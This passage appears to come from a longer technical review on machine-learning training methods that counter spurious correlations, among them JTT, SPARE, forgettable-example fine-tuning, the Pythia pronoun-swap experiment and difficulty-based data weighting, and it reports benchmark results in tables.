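The length of the first training run determines whether its mistakes can be used to identify minority examples. Suppose there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples, and the final network trains on each misclassified example 20 times as often as on each of the others. The error counts below are invented for illustration.

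| First run | Majority errors | Minority errors | Minority's share of the final training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| Well timed | 10 | 45 | 44% |
| Too long | 0 | 3 | 10% |

An untrained network guesses, so its errors contain the same share of exceptions as the data. After very long training, the network has memorised most of the exceptions and makes few errors on them. The method works between these points, when the network has learned the shortcut but has not yet fitted the exceptions. In the XOR model, this period is longer when exceptions are rarer, because the network then takes longer to learn the core feature.

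Liu and colleagues choose the length of the first run by the worst-group validation accuracy of the final network. They therefore need group labels on the validation set, and they must train another final network for each length they test. Heavy repetition is also risky, since it may have caused the collapse under class upsampling on CelebA. Mislabelled examples are also a problem, because a network that has learned the right rule will still get them "wrong" and JTT will repeat them.

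### Separating groups before errors appear

There might be no period in which errors mark the minority clearly. In a two-layer network analysed by Yang and colleagues, who define simple features by their low noise, the core feature and the shortcut both start to influence the output immediately. With equally common classes, the ratio of the shortcut's early contribution to the core feature's is

(1 − 2p) × (shortcut strength)² / (core strength)²

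At p = 0.05, the shortcut must be about 5% stronger than the core feature to outweigh it. If the shortcut is weaker than that, the network can classify minority examples correctly from early in training. The shortcut still lowers the output scores of those examples, so the network will be less confident about them than about majority examples.

A little later in training, noise matters more than strength. Yang and colleagues proved that the core feature's contribution to the network's output on majority examples is then at most about √2 × R, where R is the shortcut's noise-to-strength ratio divided by the core feature's. If R is 0.1, this limit is about 0.14, so the shortcut almost entirely determines the output on those examples.

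The SPARE method groups examples by the network's outputs instead of its errors. After one or two epochs, it clusters the outputs within each class, then restarts training and draws examples from small clusters more often. In the simplest case, an example's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the size of its cluster, so a cluster of 50 gets as much total weight as one of 950.

SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 83.1% and 81.5% for JTT. JTT also needed five to six times as much computation, not counting the search for the right first run. Yang and colleagues searched epochs 1 to 60 for the competing methods but only the first few for their own method, SPARE.

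SPARE's gain over JTT may come more from its sampling than from better grouping. On Waterbirds, applying JTT's upsampling to SPARE's groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.2%, only three points above ordinary JTT and well within the variation between runs. Replacing JTT's upsampling with SPARE's own sampling added more than five points.

Timing becomes harder when the data contain two shortcuts. In the UrbanCars dataset, the task is to classify a car as an urban or a country model, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the correct label. The table shows how many points accuracy dropped when one or both were misleading.

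| Method and length of first run | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| SPARE, 2 epochs | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

One extra epoch made JTT much worse on misleading backgrounds but better on misleading objects. Yang and colleagues explain that JTT finds too few minority examples, so it must weight them heavily, which can strengthen another correlation within that small set.

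The right time to apply SPARE can also come after the first two epochs. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a subset of ImageNet, inspected the clusters at epoch 8, and found a shortcut from green leaves to the label "insect". SPARE then raised accuracy on frogs in the minority group from 80.8% to 92.3%. Those percentages would fit a group of only 26 test photographs, in which case the gain is three photographs. On the standard benchmarks, the researchers used group labels to choose the epoch, so the clusters depended partly on those labels.

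### Changing the data at the end

Repeating difficult examples after ordinary training makes it unnecessary to identify minority examples early in training. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) looked for "forgettable" examples, which a model had classified correctly and later got wrong, or had never learned. To find them, they used a simple model that averages the words in each sentence and ignores their order. After five epochs, 63,390 of the 392,703 MultiNLI training pairs counted as forgettable.

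In the full training data, sentence pairs shared more words when the second sentence followed from the first than when it did not. Among the forgettable pairs, this difference was slightly reversed, so many of them were exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT Base on all the data for three epochs, then on the forgettable pairs for three more at a lower learning rate.

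| Fine-tuning data | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| All pairs, then forgettable pairs | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| All pairs, then equally many random pairs | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Forgettable pairs only | 68.2% | 55.4% |
| Equally many random pairs only | 79.9% | 51.8% |

The comparison with random pairs is good evidence that the gain came from the choice of examples, not the additional steps. Training on the forgettable pairs alone worked badly, so BERT benefited from them mainly after it had learned the general task. On the Quora question task, the same procedure raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.9 points.

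These figures also qualify the evidence from Tu and colleagues for longer training. BERT Base scored 62.9% on HANS after three epochs here, about the same as Tu and colleagues found after much longer fine-tuning. Something other than the number of epochs may therefore explain much of their gain over earlier work. The improvement they tracked within each run does not depend on the comparison with earlier work.

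Part of the gain on HANS came from a shift in BERT's confidence. Before the extra fine-tuning, BERT could separate many HANS pairs, but only if the confidence threshold for answering "follows" was very high. Afterwards, a threshold of 50% worked best. This resembles last-layer retraining, where the network already has useful features but weighs them badly.

The method also depends on which examples are difficult for the simple model. It did not improve results on several other tests, including one that removes pairs a model can solve from the second sentence alone. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then collected forgettable pairs from a model given only the second sentence, and accuracy on that test rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. Developers may therefore need some idea of the shortcut, even when they don't use group labels.

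Late changes to the data can also alter associations from pretraining. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of language models on about 300 billion tokens each and recorded the exact order of the data. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For one model, they also did this over the last 21%. The shorter change covered 21 billion tokens, according to the card for one of the resulting models, *pythia intervention 70m deduped*.

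They tested the models on WinoBias, which contains sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." A biased model links the pronoun to whichever profession fits the stereotype. The change reduced measured bias, and the model with 6.9 billion weights switched from favouring stereotypical pairings to favouring the opposite ones.

This is evidence that a small final part of pretraining can outweigh an association learned over a much longer period. It does not show that late data matter more than early data, since testing that would require making the same swap earlier in pretraining. Replacing nearly every "he" with "she" reverses the imbalance instead of removing it, and strengthens the correlation for professions that people already associate with women. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more targeted experiment that changes how often particular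 pronouns and professions occur together.

### More examples instead of more passes

All these methods reuse the exceptions a developer already has. The compression theory of Marty and colleagues, which adds a rule's length in bits to the bits needed to correct its predictions, makes a specific prediction about what happens when new ones arrive. A network should switch from the shortcut to the core feature when the number of examples reaches

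N = (length of core rule − length of shortcut rule) / (bits saved per example)

If the core feature is always right and the shortcut fails at rate p for both labels, the core rule saves −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per example compared with the shortcut. Suppose the core rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut.

| Minority share p | Bits saved per example | Examples needed for the switch | Exceptions among them |
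|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.811 | 2,500 | 620 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 7,000 | 350 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 24,800 | 250 |

When exceptions to the shortcut are rarer, the network needs far more data in total but somewhat fewer exceptions, because each exception adds more loss when the network relies on the shortcut.

Marty and colleagues estimated the length of a rule by training networks on growing datasets with only one useful feature. They added up the excess loss on new examples before each network had learned that feature, so a rule that a network learns from a few examples counts as short.

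The theory was tested on small networks trained to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. In one setting, the digit's shape always indicated the right label, while its colour indicated the wrong one in a quarter of cases. The networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which this switch happened had a correlation of 0.976.

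More data can also make a network less reliable. In another setting, the digit's shape gave the right label only 85% of the time. Each image also carried one of 100 watermark patterns. Half of the patterns went with one code linking colour to label and half with the opposite code, so watermark and colour together always gave the label. The networks used shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to watermark and colour once they had enough examples to learn the patterns. That rule would fail on images with other watermarks.

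Developers should prefer new examples where a simple shortcut fails over more data of the same kind. Marty and colleagues suggest that more varied training conditions would make networks switch away from the shortcut sooner. Their experiments used networks with two hidden layers and easily separated features, and even there the switch was gradual, not sudden as the theory predicts.

### Giving difficult examples more weight

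In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to language models learning mathematics. They briefly trained a model with 70 million weights on about 262,000 problems and recorded its loss on each problem at five checkpoints. They used these losses to split the problems into two clusters, then duplicated the harder cluster, about 38% of the data, when fine-tuning larger models.

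Gangavarapu and colleagues found that duplicating hard problems raised accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms, with the largest gains in the weaker models. Adding the same number of duplicates of random problems made almost no difference, and adding duplicates of easy ones lowered accuracy, so longer training does not explain the gains. However, they reported the checkpoints with the best average benchmark score and did not measure reliance on any shortcut. Harder problems may also contain more steps, which could explain the gains.

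An example's difficulty is a poor guide to ordering or weighting training data when it could have either of two causes. A common bird on an unusual background and a rare bird on its usual background can both have a high loss, but only the first is an exception to the shortcut. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) tried to score the two causes separately. They used each example's average loss over training as a low-compute estimate of how far a network must memorise it.

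One method first trains a network that gives extra weight to low-loss examples, which pushes it towards the shortcut. It then freezes this network and adds the logarithms of its predicted probabilities to the outputs of a second network. Where the shortcut already gives the right answer, the second network has little left to learn, so it concentrates on the core feature. An example's average loss in the first network measures how difficult the example is for the shortcut, and its average loss in the second measures how difficult its core feature is.

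Fazla and Hashemi choose 10% of the data by starting with examples that are difficult for the shortcut, then filling any remaining places with examples from across the range of core difficulty. The table shows worst-group accuracy after class-balanced training on this subset and on subsets of the same size chosen at random or by an ordinary difficulty score based on prediction error.

| Subset | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars variant |
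|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest examples | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Random examples | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Hardest examples | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Selection by both scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Training on the hardest examples worked much better than training on random ones for Waterbirds and the coloured digits, but much worse for MetaShift and UrbanCars. Choosing examples by both scores worked best on all four datasets. It also beat class-balanced training on the full dataset, by 11 points on Waterbirds and 18 on UrbanCars, although average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

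### Easy examples first

An ordinary curriculum starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones. If "easy" means low loss, this order is likely to do harm when the data contain a shortcut. Majority examples have low loss early in training because the shortcut works on them, so the curriculum would begin with p close to zero. In the linear calculation above, starting with only majority examples made the shortcut weight equal to the core weight.

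The damage may not be permanent, since the ratio in that calculation eventually became almost the same as under ordinary training. But a developer who stopped training soon after adding the hard examples would get a worse classifier. The harm could last longer in a network that can memorise, because it might fit the hard examples one by one and keep relying on the shortcut.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that trained networks on subsets of the data. On all four datasets that Fazla and Hashemi tested, training on the easiest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on random ones. However, they varied which examples the network saw, not the order. Gangavarapu and colleagues likewise changed how often easy problems appeared, on a task where no shortcut was measured. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did test an order, with difficult examples last, but their first phase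 used all the data instead of only the easy examples. Their success is therefore evidence for ending with difficult examples, but it doesn't show whether leaving them out at the start helps.

An easy-first curriculum could still help if it ranked images only by how hard the core feature is to recognize. On Waterbirds, it might begin with clearly visible birds, half of them on the unusual background, and add partly hidden birds later. To test both versions, researchers could train identical networks on the same images in three orders: lowest loss first, easiest birds first with balanced backgrounds, and random. They would need to measure how much each network relies on the background both when the last images are added and after many more epochs on the full set, because an early difference could fade.
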